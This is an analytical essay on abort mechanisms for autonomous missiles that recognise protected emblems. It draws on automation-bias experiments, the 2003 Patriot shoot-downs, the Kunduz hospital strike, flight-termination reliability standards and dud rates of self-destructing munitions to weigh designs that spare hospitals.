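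People with a little AI background were the most willing to follow the AI. The estimated chance of switching after its advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. If the pattern also holds for weapon operators, a short course on abort requests could make them more credulous than no course would.

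But switching wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes correct. Participants also had good reason to listen to it, because in the practice rounds they identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing between two answers.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with people who were better at the task, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the chance of following it, which was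 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets' practice scores were also higher, at 77% compared with 52% for the public. The gap remained after the statistical model accounted for these scores, but the model doesn't account for other differences between people who choose a military academy and people who don't.

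The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. This probably overstates their distrust by a wide margin. The measure counts anyone who did not switch after correct advice, and the total of 516 trials is close to the number expected if Kahn and colleagues included every easy round with AI advice. (Five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, gives about 524.) If they did, many of the "rejections" would be cadets keeping an answer that was already right.

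The time limit in these experiments was close to the one for an abort request, but participants formed their own opinion before learning the machine's classification. An operator who receives a request sees the classification first, with the supposed cross already outlined, which could make it harder to see anything else there.

The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, while most abort requests would be false. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. After months of false requests, operators are therefore more likely to dismiss a real request than to approve every one. The USS *Vincennes* may be an example of dismissal. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified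 an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often after advice when the experimenters said the adviser had been extensively tested as when they said it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. This is some evidence that operators would use a record of past requests if the screen showed one.

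Neither experiment measured what happens when the machine gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation didn't prompt them. These errors may be the most dangerous effect of abort requests. A detector that misses a red cross sends no request, and an operator who has learned to rely on requests may then assume the roof is unmarked. The people in the building would be worse off than if an ordinary missile had been used, because its operator might have looked at the picture more carefully.

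### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and shoots them down. During the invasion of Iraq, it operated mostly automatically while its crews were "on the loop", meaning that they supervised it and could intervene.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. US Central Command blamed a fault in the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly. The Patriot crew believed they were defending themselves and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 but didn't fire, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*.

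On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and notified its headquarters, the Information Coordination Center. The centre also labelled the jet's track as a missile, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A Patriot missile hit the jet and killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, later criticised how the Army had used the Patriot system. Its report, quoted by MIT Technology Review, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said operators were trained to trust the system. US forces had deployed 40 batteries and their allies another 22, and together they shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is consistent with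 two aircraft in eleven engagements. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

The crews' mistake was to believe a machine that reported a threat, which doesn't show that people can't supervise a fast weapon. An operator who believed every abort request would waste weapons but spare people. The same trust becomes dangerous when the detector misses a marker, particularly if the operator's screen displays a message such as "no protected markers found". It would be safer to leave that message out.

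The coordination centre's mistake is more directly relevant, because the centre was a second group of people the battery could consult, and it repeated the error. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shoot-downs as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. A second group does little to catch a fault if both groups rely on the same faulty track. An army that wants a second person to check abort requests should therefore send that person the picture, since the words "red cross detected" would only tell them the first judgement.

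### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

The aircraft that attacked the Kunduz hospital was an AC-130, a gunship that circles its target while the crew fires its cannons. No autonomous weapon was involved, and people could have stopped the attack at any moment, but they took at least half an hour to do so.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had sent its coordinates to the US and Afghan authorities again on 29 September, as fighting spread through the city. The US Department of Defense and the US Army both confirmed receipt and assured MSF that they had passed the coordinates on. On 2 October, staff put two MSF flags on the roof. That night, the hospital was also one of the few buildings in the city with full electricity, according to an internal review that MSF (2015) published a month after the attack.

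The MSF hospital in Kunduz was correctly entered on the US military's No Strike List, but the gunship's crew didn't have ready access to the list during the strike. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* also says that the building had no internationally recognised emblem, such as a red cross, that the crew could readily see at night.

The crew had taken off an hour early with little information, expecting to receive the rest in flight, but the aircraft's satellite system failed, cutting off data, video and text messages. Over Kunduz, someone apparently fired a missile at the gunship, and the crew moved it several miles away. From there the sensors could no longer follow coordinates accurately, and the coordinates of the intended target, a Taliban-held compound, led the crew to an open field. They asked for a description instead.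 The U.S. Department of Defense admits in its *Lessons Learned Vignette* that it could have fitted many buildings in the city. The crew settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the real target.

The aircrew in the Kunduz airstrike had doubts about the target. For more than an hour they watched people walking around the building and saw nobody who appeared to be armed. They repeatedly asked the ground controller directing air strikes for a US Special Forces team to confirm the target, and he answered "affirm". The crew didn't know that he couldn't see the target, that his video receiver wasn't working, or that he was relaying a description from Afghan troops. The aircraft's commander "finally relented", in the words of *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), and ordered the strike.

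The crew's questions amounted to abort requests. They could see the building, had reason to doubt that it was the target, and put their questions to someone with the authority to call off the attack. He answered every time, but without their view of the building he couldn't judge whether they were right. He and his team were also exhausted after about five days of fighting, and the investigation listed fatigue among the causes, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016).

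The next table combines the American accounts with MSF's log of its calls and text messages. Resolute Support was the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan.

| Local time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| About 2:08 a.m. | The gunship opens fire (MSF says between 2:00 and 2:08) | Both |
| 2:19 | MSF in Kabul phones Resolute Support | Both |
| About 2:20 | A phone warning reaches the command staff overseeing the mission | US |
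| About 2:28 | The command staff ask the ground team whether the gunship is hitting a trauma centre | US |
| 2:32 | MSF calls a UN liaison officer in Afghanistan and a Defense Department contact in Washington | MSF |
| About 2:38 | The ground commander realises what is happening and halts the strike | US |
| 2:45 | The UN liaison texts that the warning has gone through "several channels" | MSF |
| 2:52 | Resolute Support replies that it still doesn't know what happened | MSF |
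| 2:56 | MSF texts Resolute Support again, insisting that the strikes stop | MSF |
| 2:59 | Resolute Support answers, "I'll do my best, praying for you all" | MSF |
| 3:13 | MSF tells the UN liaison that the strikes have stopped | MSF |

The American investigation and MSF disagree about when the firing ended. The investigation put its length at 30 minutes and nine seconds. MSF interviewed its staff and estimated about an hour, though some of them said an hour and a quarter. People in Kabul and New York may have kept sending warnings after the firing stopped because they didn't know it had ended, but that wouldn't explain the longer estimates from people who were in the hospital.

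The ceasefire came 19 minutes after MSF's first call by the American timeline, and 54 minutes after it by MSF's log. The phone calls connected, and the controller radioed for a ceasefire once he knew what was happening. Almost all of the delay in between came from people passing the warning along. U.S. Central Command says that it was unclear at first who was attacking the hospital, that the message travelled through several levels of command, and that several people took inadequate steps during this time.

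The U.S. Department of Defense says that commanders must verify such reports and that verification took about 20 minutes. They could have ordered a pause while they checked. Nobody knew which aircraft was involved, so the order might have had to cover every aircraft over Kunduz, and the ground team was under fire and depended on air support. A few minutes' pause would therefore have endangered the ground team, but that seems much less harmful than continuing to fire on a hospital.

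Nineteen minutes is about 110 times as long as the abort window of the cruise missile that recognises a painted cross. The missile's whole flight lasts 45 minutes, but somebody would have to raise the alarm in the first 26. MSF knew about the attack because shells were already hitting the building. The medical team in the warehouse would have no such warning before the single missile hit, and phoning afterwards would be too late.

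Faster communications might have prevented the strike, though they wouldn't have shortened it much. With a working video link, the controller could have seen what the crew saw. With access to the No Strike List, the crew could have identified the building, though they might not have been sure which entry applied because their sensors pointed to an open field. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) recommended a standard procedure for using the list and backup means of communication. After the report's release, MSF was still asking which forces had "eyes on the target".

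### When human context helps

Supporters of human control argue that people understand a situation in ways that no detector can. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to act as a fail-safe, partly because machine-learning software makes strange mistakes that a human would easily notice. This is a good argument when the operator has a clear picture. For example, an operator who can read a pharmacy's sign will know that the red shape above it isn't a red cross emblem.

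People also help when they know something the weapon can't sense. A UN officer may have just reported that a clinic moved into the warehouse, or the operator may have watched soldiers unload ammunition there all morning. The Kunduz crew learned a lot by watching for an hour, and their doubts were justified.

Context can also mislead, as it did the Israeli officers who took a guard's shots as a sign that the World Central Kitchen convoy had been hijacked. An operator who joins an attack seven seconds before the deadline and sees the same blurred pixels as the software has almost no context to add. The human advantage comes from separate information and the time to use it, so with a fast missile the operator has to learn most of that information before the request arrives. Someone who planned the strike and has the old satellite picture on the screen is much better placed to judge than whoever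 happens to be on duty.

For targets that people chose in advance, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the operator only to confirm, before every attack, that nothing important has changed. An abort request falls short of that because the software sends it only after detecting a marker. If the software missed a marker, the attack would go ahead without any human check. The request would therefore work best alongside a final confirmation that the operator would have to give even if the detector had found nothing, for example at the contact 5 kilometres from the target suggested earlier.

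The operator also needs the authority to abort without asking a commander, because asking would use up the whole window. Kunduz shows how long a chain of command can take even when the phones work. But formal authority may not be enough. The gunship's commander at Kunduz held his fire for over an hour and then gave in to someone who knew less about the building. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An operator who aborts a lawful attack has visibly wasted an expensive missile, while one who hesitates until time runs out can say the decision came too late.

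An army could counter this pressure by promising not to punish anyone for aborting in good faith. It could also let anyone who has seen the picture abort the attack, but accept an order to continue only from someone who has seen it. Under that rule, the controller's "affirm" at Kunduz would not have counted.

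## What happens to the weapon after an abort

An operator who calls off an attack in time still has a missile in the air, with a warhead, some unburnt fuel and a speed of 240 metres per second. The missile has to come down somewhere. Where and how it does so determines whether the abort spares the people under the red cross, and whether it endangers somebody else. An automatic abort leaves the same problem. There are five main ways to end the attack:

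| Method | What it needs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Turning away | Working controls, and enough height and distance to turn | A live weapon that still has to end its flight |
| Climbing or circling | An engine and spare fuel | The same live weapon, a few minutes later |
| Flying to a crash point | Fuel, navigation and an empty place chosen in advance | A crater, or wreckage and perhaps an unexploded warhead |
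| Disarming the warhead | A fuze that can return to a safe state, and very little time | An intact missile, still on course for the building |
| Self-destruction | An explosive charge, and plenty of distance from the site | Debris over a wide area |

A weapon can combine several of these. It could turn away from the hospital, fly to an empty field and disarm its warhead on the way.

### Turning away and circling

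Aircrews sometimes steer guided bombs away from a target after releasing them. A laser-guided bomb follows a spot of laser light that the crew keeps on the target. The crew can divert the bomb to an empty field by moving the spot there, provided the bomb has enough height and speed left. The Israeli military has published videos of missiles being diverted after people appeared near the target. Because the military chooses which videos to release, they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

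A diverted bomb usually still explodes where it lands, and diverting it works only if the crew notices the problem early enough. In April 1999 a NATO bomb hit a passenger train on a railway bridge in Serbia. Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the next day that the man guiding it had seen the train with less than a second to go, too late to divert the bomb.

A weapon in a steep dive also needs enough height to pull out. The cruise missile in the worked example can accelerate sideways or upwards at about five times the acceleration of gravity, so at its speed the tightest turn it can make has a radius of nearly 1.2 kilometres. It would lose about 160 metres of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive and about 590 metres pulling out of a 60-degree dive. In the steeper dive, it would have to start pulling out about 680 metres from the roof to avoid hitting the ground, which is further than the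 500 metres assumed earlier for a sideways turn. If it turned sideways instead, it would crash beside the building with a live warhead.

Circling suits slow weapons best. AeroVironment, the American maker of the small loitering munition Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator break off an attack and resume it later. A cruise missile could circle too, but it would need reserve fuel. In a gentler turn, at two times the acceleration of gravity, each lap would be about 18 kilometres long and take 77 seconds, so enough fuel for 50 kilometres would last about three and a half minutes. That is plenty of time for an operator who needs ten seconds, or even for a phone call to a colleague with a newer satellite picture. But the reserve takes up room that designers could use for range or a larger warhead, and every lap gives the air defences around the target another chance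 to shoot.

A weapon that circles after an abort eventually runs out of fuel, so circling alone doesn't end the attack. Unless the weapon can land, it still needs a place to crash or a way to destroy itself.

### Flying to a crash point

Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile already in service, can end its own attack. It climbs near the target and uses a thermal camera to confirm the target's location before diving. If it can't find the target, it diverts to a crash point to avoid harming people or property nearby, according to UK Defence Journal's *The use of Storm Shadow missiles by Ukraine*. Nobody can redirect it after launch, so operators can't send it an abort command or request.

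This is an automatic abort, but the trigger is a missing target, not a protected marker. If a medical team painted a cross on the warehouse roof, the building would keep its shape, and a missile of this kind might well recognise it and attack. Engineers would have to add software that looks for markers, but they wouldn't have to invent a way to end the flight. Storm Shadow is therefore better evidence that Galliott and Scholz's proposal is feasible than anything in their own article, at least for what happens after the weapon recognises a marker.

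Planners choose the crash point, like the target, before launch, using information that may be weeks old. A field that was empty in the satellite picture may now hold a camp for people who fled the town. Planners could reduce this risk by choosing several crash points along the route and checking them as carefully as targets. The missile also has to be able to reach a crash point after a late abort. A point a few kilometres beyond the target is easier to reach than one behind the missile, because reversing course takes about 15 seconds at the turning rate assumed earlier.

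Crash points also carry a risk for the armed force that uses them, because the enemy can study a missile that comes down in one piece. The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow Missile Falls Into Russian Hands* argues that the more Russia learns about such a missile's seeker and computer, the better it can adapt to the missile. It adds that the loss may matter less for a weapon that had been in service for 20 years. Wreckage can also end up in an allied country. After British aircraft had attacked caves in northern Iraq with Storm Shadows, an Iraqi news website published photographs of wreckage found south of Mosul, which an Iraqi security source had taken for a drone. Janes, a defence publisher, judged it to be a Storm Shadow or its French version, SCALP, that had apparently fallen short.

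### Disarming the warhead

Disarming is the quickest method, since an electronic fuze can in principle cancel the explosion in a fraction of a second. But the missile keeps flying. Assuming it weighs a tonne, at 240 metres per second it carries about 29 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of 7 kilograms of TNT. It would smash through the building's roof, and its remaining fuel could start a fire. That is still far better than the explosion of a warhead weighing several hundred kilograms, so disarming makes sense as a last resort when it is too late to turn the missile away.

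A disarmed warhead can also remain dangerous after the crash. The best evidence comes from cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, called bomblets or submunitions, over a wide area. The M85, an Israeli-made bomblet fired in artillery shells, is one of the most studied. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) explained that a bomblet's arming process can stop at any point, and that an outside force can often restart it. They therefore rejected the distinction that manufacturers and some governments used to make between "hazardous" duds, which had armed before failing, and "non-hazardous" ones, which had not.

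Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate* describes tests of whether unarmed duds can explode during rough handling and transport. Experimenters put duds from Norwegian test firings into concrete mixers to imitate those conditions. About 24% of the duds exploded (19.4% of the M85s and 35% of a German type), and the tests destroyed 32 mixers.

These percentages don't apply to a cruise missile, whose fuze is very different from the small mechanical one on a bomblet. But they do show that "unarmed" describes the fuze, while "self-deactivated" means that the weapon can no longer explode. To ensure that, designers would also have to consider what a violent crash, a fire or a curious child could do to the explosive. Clearance teams would still have to find and remove the warhead.

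### Where the pieces land

After a missile self-destructs, its pieces keep moving forward and may still reach the hospital, although self-destruction does keep an intact missile from hitting it and leaves no intact warhead in a field.

Suppose the missile is flying level, 100 metres above the ground, when it breaks up with a hospital 500 metres ahead. The pieces take about 4.5 seconds to fall:

time to fall = √(2 × 100 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 4.5 seconds

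At 240 metres per second, they would travel about 1,080 metres in that time without air resistance. They would pass nearly 80 metres above the hospital and hit whatever lies beyond it.

Air resistance reduces how far the pieces travel, but this may be worse for the hospital, because a piece that would have flown over the roof can land on it instead. The next table gives rough estimates for four pieces of assumed weight and size. It also assumes a drag coefficient of 1 (typical of a blunt object), no wind, and no extra push from the explosion.

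| Piece | Weight | Width | Lands about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact warhead | 450 kg | 40 cm | 1,020 m ahead |
| Engine part | 60 kg | 30 cm | 860 m ahead |
| Part of the frame | 10 kg | 25 cm | 480 m ahead |
| Skin panel | 1 kg | 50 cm | 30 m ahead |

The hospital is inside this debris field. Part of the frame would land almost at its door, and wind could carry light panels much further than the distances in the table.

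The explosion adds to the danger. If the missile destroys itself by setting off its warhead, it throws metal fragments in all directions, many at more than a kilometre per second, and some could hit the hospital. If a smaller charge cuts the missile apart, the warhead may fall intact and explode when it lands. In either case, unburnt fuel can spray over the area and catch fire.

A missile in a dive poses a different problem because it is already heading for the building. If it breaks up 500 metres from the roof in a 30-degree dive, gravity bends the path of the heaviest pieces only slightly in the remaining two seconds. They would land about 30 metres short of the building, and many would then bounce or slide into it.

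The missile in level flight would have to break up more than 1,080 metres from the hospital for all the pieces to land short of it. That is more than twice the 500 metres needed for turning away. If the missile recognises a painted cross at 3 kilometres, it has 8 seconds to abort by self-destruction, compared with 10.4 seconds by turning. If it recognises the cross at 1 kilometre, it is too close to destroy itself safely, though it could still turn. Flying higher would not help, because the pieces would travel further forward before landing.

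Hinck and colleagues describe missiles that "disintegrate on their own". Such missiles would be safest if they turned away first and blew up over open ground. The procedure Hinck and colleagues give for fixed sites already has the weapon steer out of the protected zone, so the weapon would only need to delay exploding until it has left.

People who launch rockets have faced this choice for decades, because large rockets carry a flight termination system that can destroy them if they go off course. O'Callaghan, a journalist writing for *Aerospace America*, describes several cases. In February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B pitched over just after lift-off. According to Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, the Chinese decided not to trigger its termination system because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The rocket crashed close to a village. The Chinese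 government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggested hundreds. Eleazer's account of the decision is second-hand, but the reasoning is plausible.

In July 2011, safety officials in California destroyed an unarmed US ballistic missile that had started to fly east over land instead of west over the Pacific. Nobody was hurt. Burton Catledge, who commanded an Air Force unit responsible for launches, told O'Callaghan that they "couldn't confirm whether there was anybody in the area" where the debris fell. An army that destroys a missile over a foreign town would know even less about who is below.

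### The standard for rockets

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight safety system analysis* (2011) requires an analysis showing that a commercial rocket's termination system has a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a 95% confidence level. Roughly, this means 95% confidence that the system would fail no more than once in a thousand uses.

Proving this reliability by testing alone would take 2,995 tests without a failure. Destroying that many rockets is impractical, so the rule accepts a calculation based on the reliability of the parts. The calculation must account for storage, transport and handling, and a separate analysis must identify any single fault that could disable the system. Engineers must also show that the system would still work while the rocket is tumbling or breaking up. A radio link must have at least four times the signal power it needs under the worst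 expected conditions.

A newer American scheme sets two levels of reliability. FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), draft guidance from the US aviation regulator, covers rockets for which a foreseeable failure would cause between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator doesn't control. These rockets need a system with a reliability of 0.9 at 95% confidence, which 29 successful tests in a row would demonstrate. Above 0.01 expected casualties, the system must be more reliable. If the rules applied to weapons in combat, a cruise missile heading for an occupied hospital would clearly belong in the stricter group.

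The FAA also defines reliability in a way that suits weapons. The system must end a flight when necessary, and it must not end one that is going normally. The first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, in May 2017, showed why the second requirement matters. A safety officer ended the flight after losing contact with the rocket, and the cause turned out to be a programming error in ground equipment. A missile could also explode by mistake in a ship's magazine or under an aircraft's wing, so a destruct charge adds a risk for the crew of the ship or aircraft carrying it.

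### Starship's 40 seconds

Even a system that receives the command and fires its charges can fail to destroy the vehicle. When SpaceX first launched Starship on top of its booster, in April 2023, the rocket lost steering and began to tumble. Its automatic system issued a destruct command and fired all its detonators, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, until it reached denser air and broke up over the Gulf of Mexico.

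Elon Musk said SpaceX needed more detonation cord to break open Starship's tanks, particularly at high altitude, Foust reported in *Starship after the dust settles*. The charges had probably been too weak for such a large rocket. On launch day, though, the regulator passed on SpaceX's report that the system "activated as intended", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD* (2023). An army could similarly mistake a failed missile abort for a successful one if it judged success by commands sent or detonators fired.

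In 40 seconds, the cruise missile in the example would fly 9.6 kilometres, almost four times the distance left for an abort when it recognises a painted cross. A missile is far smaller and easier to break than Starship, so a delay that long is unlikely. But even a two-second delay would matter, because the missile would fly another 480 metres towards a hospital.

Starship's computer did decide quickly. Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to terminate a flight, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. Those operators are trained specialists who are watching one rocket and expecting trouble, so the ten seconds assumed earlier for someone who has to interpret an unexpected picture is not especially slow.

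### Bomblets that should have destroyed themselves

Self-destruct devices face a harsher test in combat than on a launch range. According to Human Rights Watch, the M85 bomblet has an older version and a newer one with a self-destruct device. The device is supposed to explode the bomblet if it fails to explode on impact. Most references gave a failure rate below 1%, and some gave a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%. During negotiations over a ban on cluster munitions in 2007, several governments argued that bomblets this reliable should stay legal.

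King and colleagues went to southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85 bomblets in 2006, and compared the number of duds on the ground with the number fired. At the three sites with enough data, the failure rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. The study was published by Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears unexploded weapons and supported a ban, but a Norwegian government defence laboratory took part, and the method was cautious because it left out cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly. The ground conditions in Lebanon also generally made the bomblets more likely to explode.

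Many of the duds had failed because damage stopped the part that moves to arm the fuze. A bomblet could be damaged as it left the shell by excessive spin, a collision or fragments from another bomblet's explosion. The impact fuze and the self-destruct device both depended on the arming part, so neither could work if it could not move. A missile that uses its normal fuze to destroy itself would have the same weakness.

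The tests had also not shown how well the self-destruct device worked by itself, because testers usually fired onto hard ground, where nearly every bomblet exploded on impact and didn't need the device. If, for example, the impact fuze worked 95% of the time and the self-destruct device independently worked 80% of the time, only 1% of bomblets would fail, and the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99% reliability. But an abort depends on the self-destruct device alone, which would fail one time in five. An army should therefore ask how reliable the abort mechanism is by itself.

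There are good reasons to expect self-destruction to fail less often in a missile than in a bomblet. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied a new edition of the M85 study, says that bomblets are so small that designers have to sacrifice reliability for effect. A cruise missile has room for a second battery, a second detonator and a computer that tests them in flight. Single warheads would also leave fewer duds at the same failure rate. In the notice's calculation, a 10% failure rate would leave 50 duds from 500 missiles with single warheads and 47,500 from 500 missiles carrying 950 bomblets each. In the earlier example, 10,000 attacks without any false markers led to 109 alarms. If every alarm caused an automatic abort and a tenth of the self-destructions failed, there would be about 11 failures. However, each one could leave a warhead a thousand times heavier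 than an M85 or let an intact missile hit a building.

### American mines in Kuwait

The United States used about 118,000 self-destructing landmines in the 1991 Gulf War. Aircraft or artillery scattered them, and timers were supposed to destroy them after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If a mine failed to self-destruct, its battery would run down within 120 days and leave it inoperable. The US Department of Defense put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99% and that of the battery backup at more than 99.999%. Its mine office reported that tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years had left none live.

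At the claimed failure rate, about 12 of the 118,000 mines should have failed to self-destruct. A contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors reported 1,977 duds, according to *Military Operations* (2002), an investigation by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Former employees of the contractor said that the mines had not self-destructed and that their teams treated them as hazardous. Some believed they had seen mines explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war.

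The Department of Defense (2002) replied that GAO's draft report contained factual inaccuracies and speculation. It was right to question some of the contractor's data. The contractor listed 746 duds of one type of artillery-delivered antitank mine, but American forces had recorded firing only 432. Either people misidentified some of the mines or the records were incomplete.

The discrepancy remains even when the disputed mine type is excluded. Most of the mines used were Gators, and aircraft dropped 116,770 of them. The contractor found 1,046 Gators in a single sector, or 0.9% of all those used in the war. That is about 90 times the rate the department claimed, before counting any in the other six sectors or in Iraq. Misidentification would have to be very common to explain the difference. GAO also noted that the department offered no alternative figures and had used the same contractor's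 data in its own study of clearance costs.

Other military documents gave higher failure rates than the official figure. According to a 1998 Army field manual, 2 to 5% of scatterable mines "fail to self-destruct as intended". An Army study in 2000 reported dud rates of more than 7% and more than 10% for two versions of the artillery-delivered antitank mine. In a test of another system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one was a dud that could still explode. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a failure. A manufacturer may count only the mines that would explode, but anyone clearing a field has to treat every intact mine as live.

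The most useful lesson for an abort system is probably that the mines were less reliable in combat than in tests. Sand, snow, slopes and vegetation all made them less reliable. A missile faces different stresses, such as years in storage, a violent launch and damage from air defences, and a test on a calm day may include none of them. Turning the missile away has an advantage here because its fins and navigation have already been working for 45 minutes, whereas the destruct charge has to work on its first use.

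### The missile that fell on Przewodów

Air-defence missiles also need a way to end a failed attack, because most of their targets are above places where people live. On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about 6 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men.

Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile, a Soviet-designed S-300, fired to intercept the Russian attack. President Zelensky initially denied that it was Ukrainian. S-300 missiles are supposed to destroy themselves in the air if they miss. If the Polish and NATO leaders were right, this one failed to do so, but they gave no technical explanation.

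The deaths also show the danger of an abort that only makes a missile miss the hospital. Without a crash point or a working destruct system, the missile may fly on and kill people further along its path, even in another country.

### Treaty standards for mines, torpedoes and bomblets

Governments have long had rules for weapons that remain dangerous after they stop being useful. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers contact mines at sea, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss their target.

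The torpedo rule is the closest of these to a missile abort, because it concerns a moving weapon whose attack has failed. It requires the torpedo to become harmless but leaves the method to the designer. A torpedo can sink, which removes most of the danger. A missile over a town has no similarly safe place to fall, so for a missile "harmless" would have to include where it lands.

Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), gives percentages. For antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, it sets two limits:

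- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- Self-destruction and a backup that deactivates the mine must together leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

These limits apply to the design, and they allow days or months for a process that a missile must finish in seconds. A type of mine could fail to self-destruct a thousand times as often as the US Department of Defense claimed for its own mines and still meet the first limit. The limits rely mainly on the backup, the battery running down, but a missile that fails to self-destruct will hit the ground long before that happens.

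The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions sets no maximum failure rate. King and colleagues had argued that nobody could reliably check whether a weapon met one, because tests predicted failure rates in combat so poorly. The treaty bans most cluster munitions but exempts some weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions. Each submunition must weigh more than 4 kilograms, detect and attack a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The M85 submunition, at about 300 grams, is too light to qualify. The SMArt 155 shell, which searches for vehicles but can't recognize a red cross, generally counts as exempt. Its two submunitions destroy themselves if they find no target, so this weapon, too, already has a form of automatic abort.

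None of these treaties sets a standard for a missile that ends its attack over a protected site. If an army borrowed the 10% limit for mines, the abort mechanism could fail one time in ten. With a detector that recognises 95% of real markers, the weapons in the earlier example would then spare an average of 8.6 out of ten protected sites, compared with 9.5 if the mechanism never failed. At the rocket standard of 99.9% reliability, the average would be almost 9.5, and any further improvement would have to come from the detector. These figures count an abort as successful only if the site survives, so a test would have to measure where the warhead and wreckage land as well as whether the charge goes off.

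## What the weapon should do if nobody answers

Even a missile with a good detector and a dependable way to end its flight will sometimes send an abort request and get no reply. The link may be down, or the operator may be busy with another missile. Designers can choose between three ways of dealing with this:

- **Continue unless told to abort.** The weapon sends a request and carries on with its attack. Only an order from a person stops it.
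- **Abort unless told to continue.** The weapon sends the same request, but it ends its attack when the abort window closes unless a person has told it to go on.
- **Automatic abort.** The weapon ends its attack when it recognises a marker, without sending a request.

The first two designs would produce different results only when a request was not answered in time. If no request were ever answered in time, the first would be no better than an ordinary missile, and the second would amount to an automatic abort.

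US military policy already has rules for related situations. Under a 2012 Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that lost communications could not select and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. It could still finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen. The department replaced that directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is closer to the second design. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander and operator intended must now end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

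Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that the older text set only a time limit. The new text adds a geographic limit and allows others. A commander could presumably make the absence of a protected marker one of those limits, in which case the weapon would abort if it detected a marker and nobody answered.

American targeting doctrine may be moving the other way. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April 2026 revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If a person only monitors an attack, the attack continues until that person objects.

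### What each design costs

We can compare the designs using the 10,000 attacks from the false-alarm example. Ten are heading for protected sites by mistake. On average, the detector recognises 9.5 of those sites and raises 99.9 false alarms over the other 9,990 targets. Suppose that an answer arrives in time for 60% of requests, and that the person answering recognises 90% of real markers and 80% of false alarms. Suppose also that hitting a protected site has a harm score of 50 and losing a lawful attack has a score of 1. All these figures are assumptions, and the last two are moral judgements as well.

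| Design | Protected sites hit | Lawful attacks lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10 | 0 | 10 × 50 = 500 |
| Continue unless told to abort | 10 − (9.5 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 4.87 | 99.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 12.0 | 243.5 + 12.0 = 255.5 |
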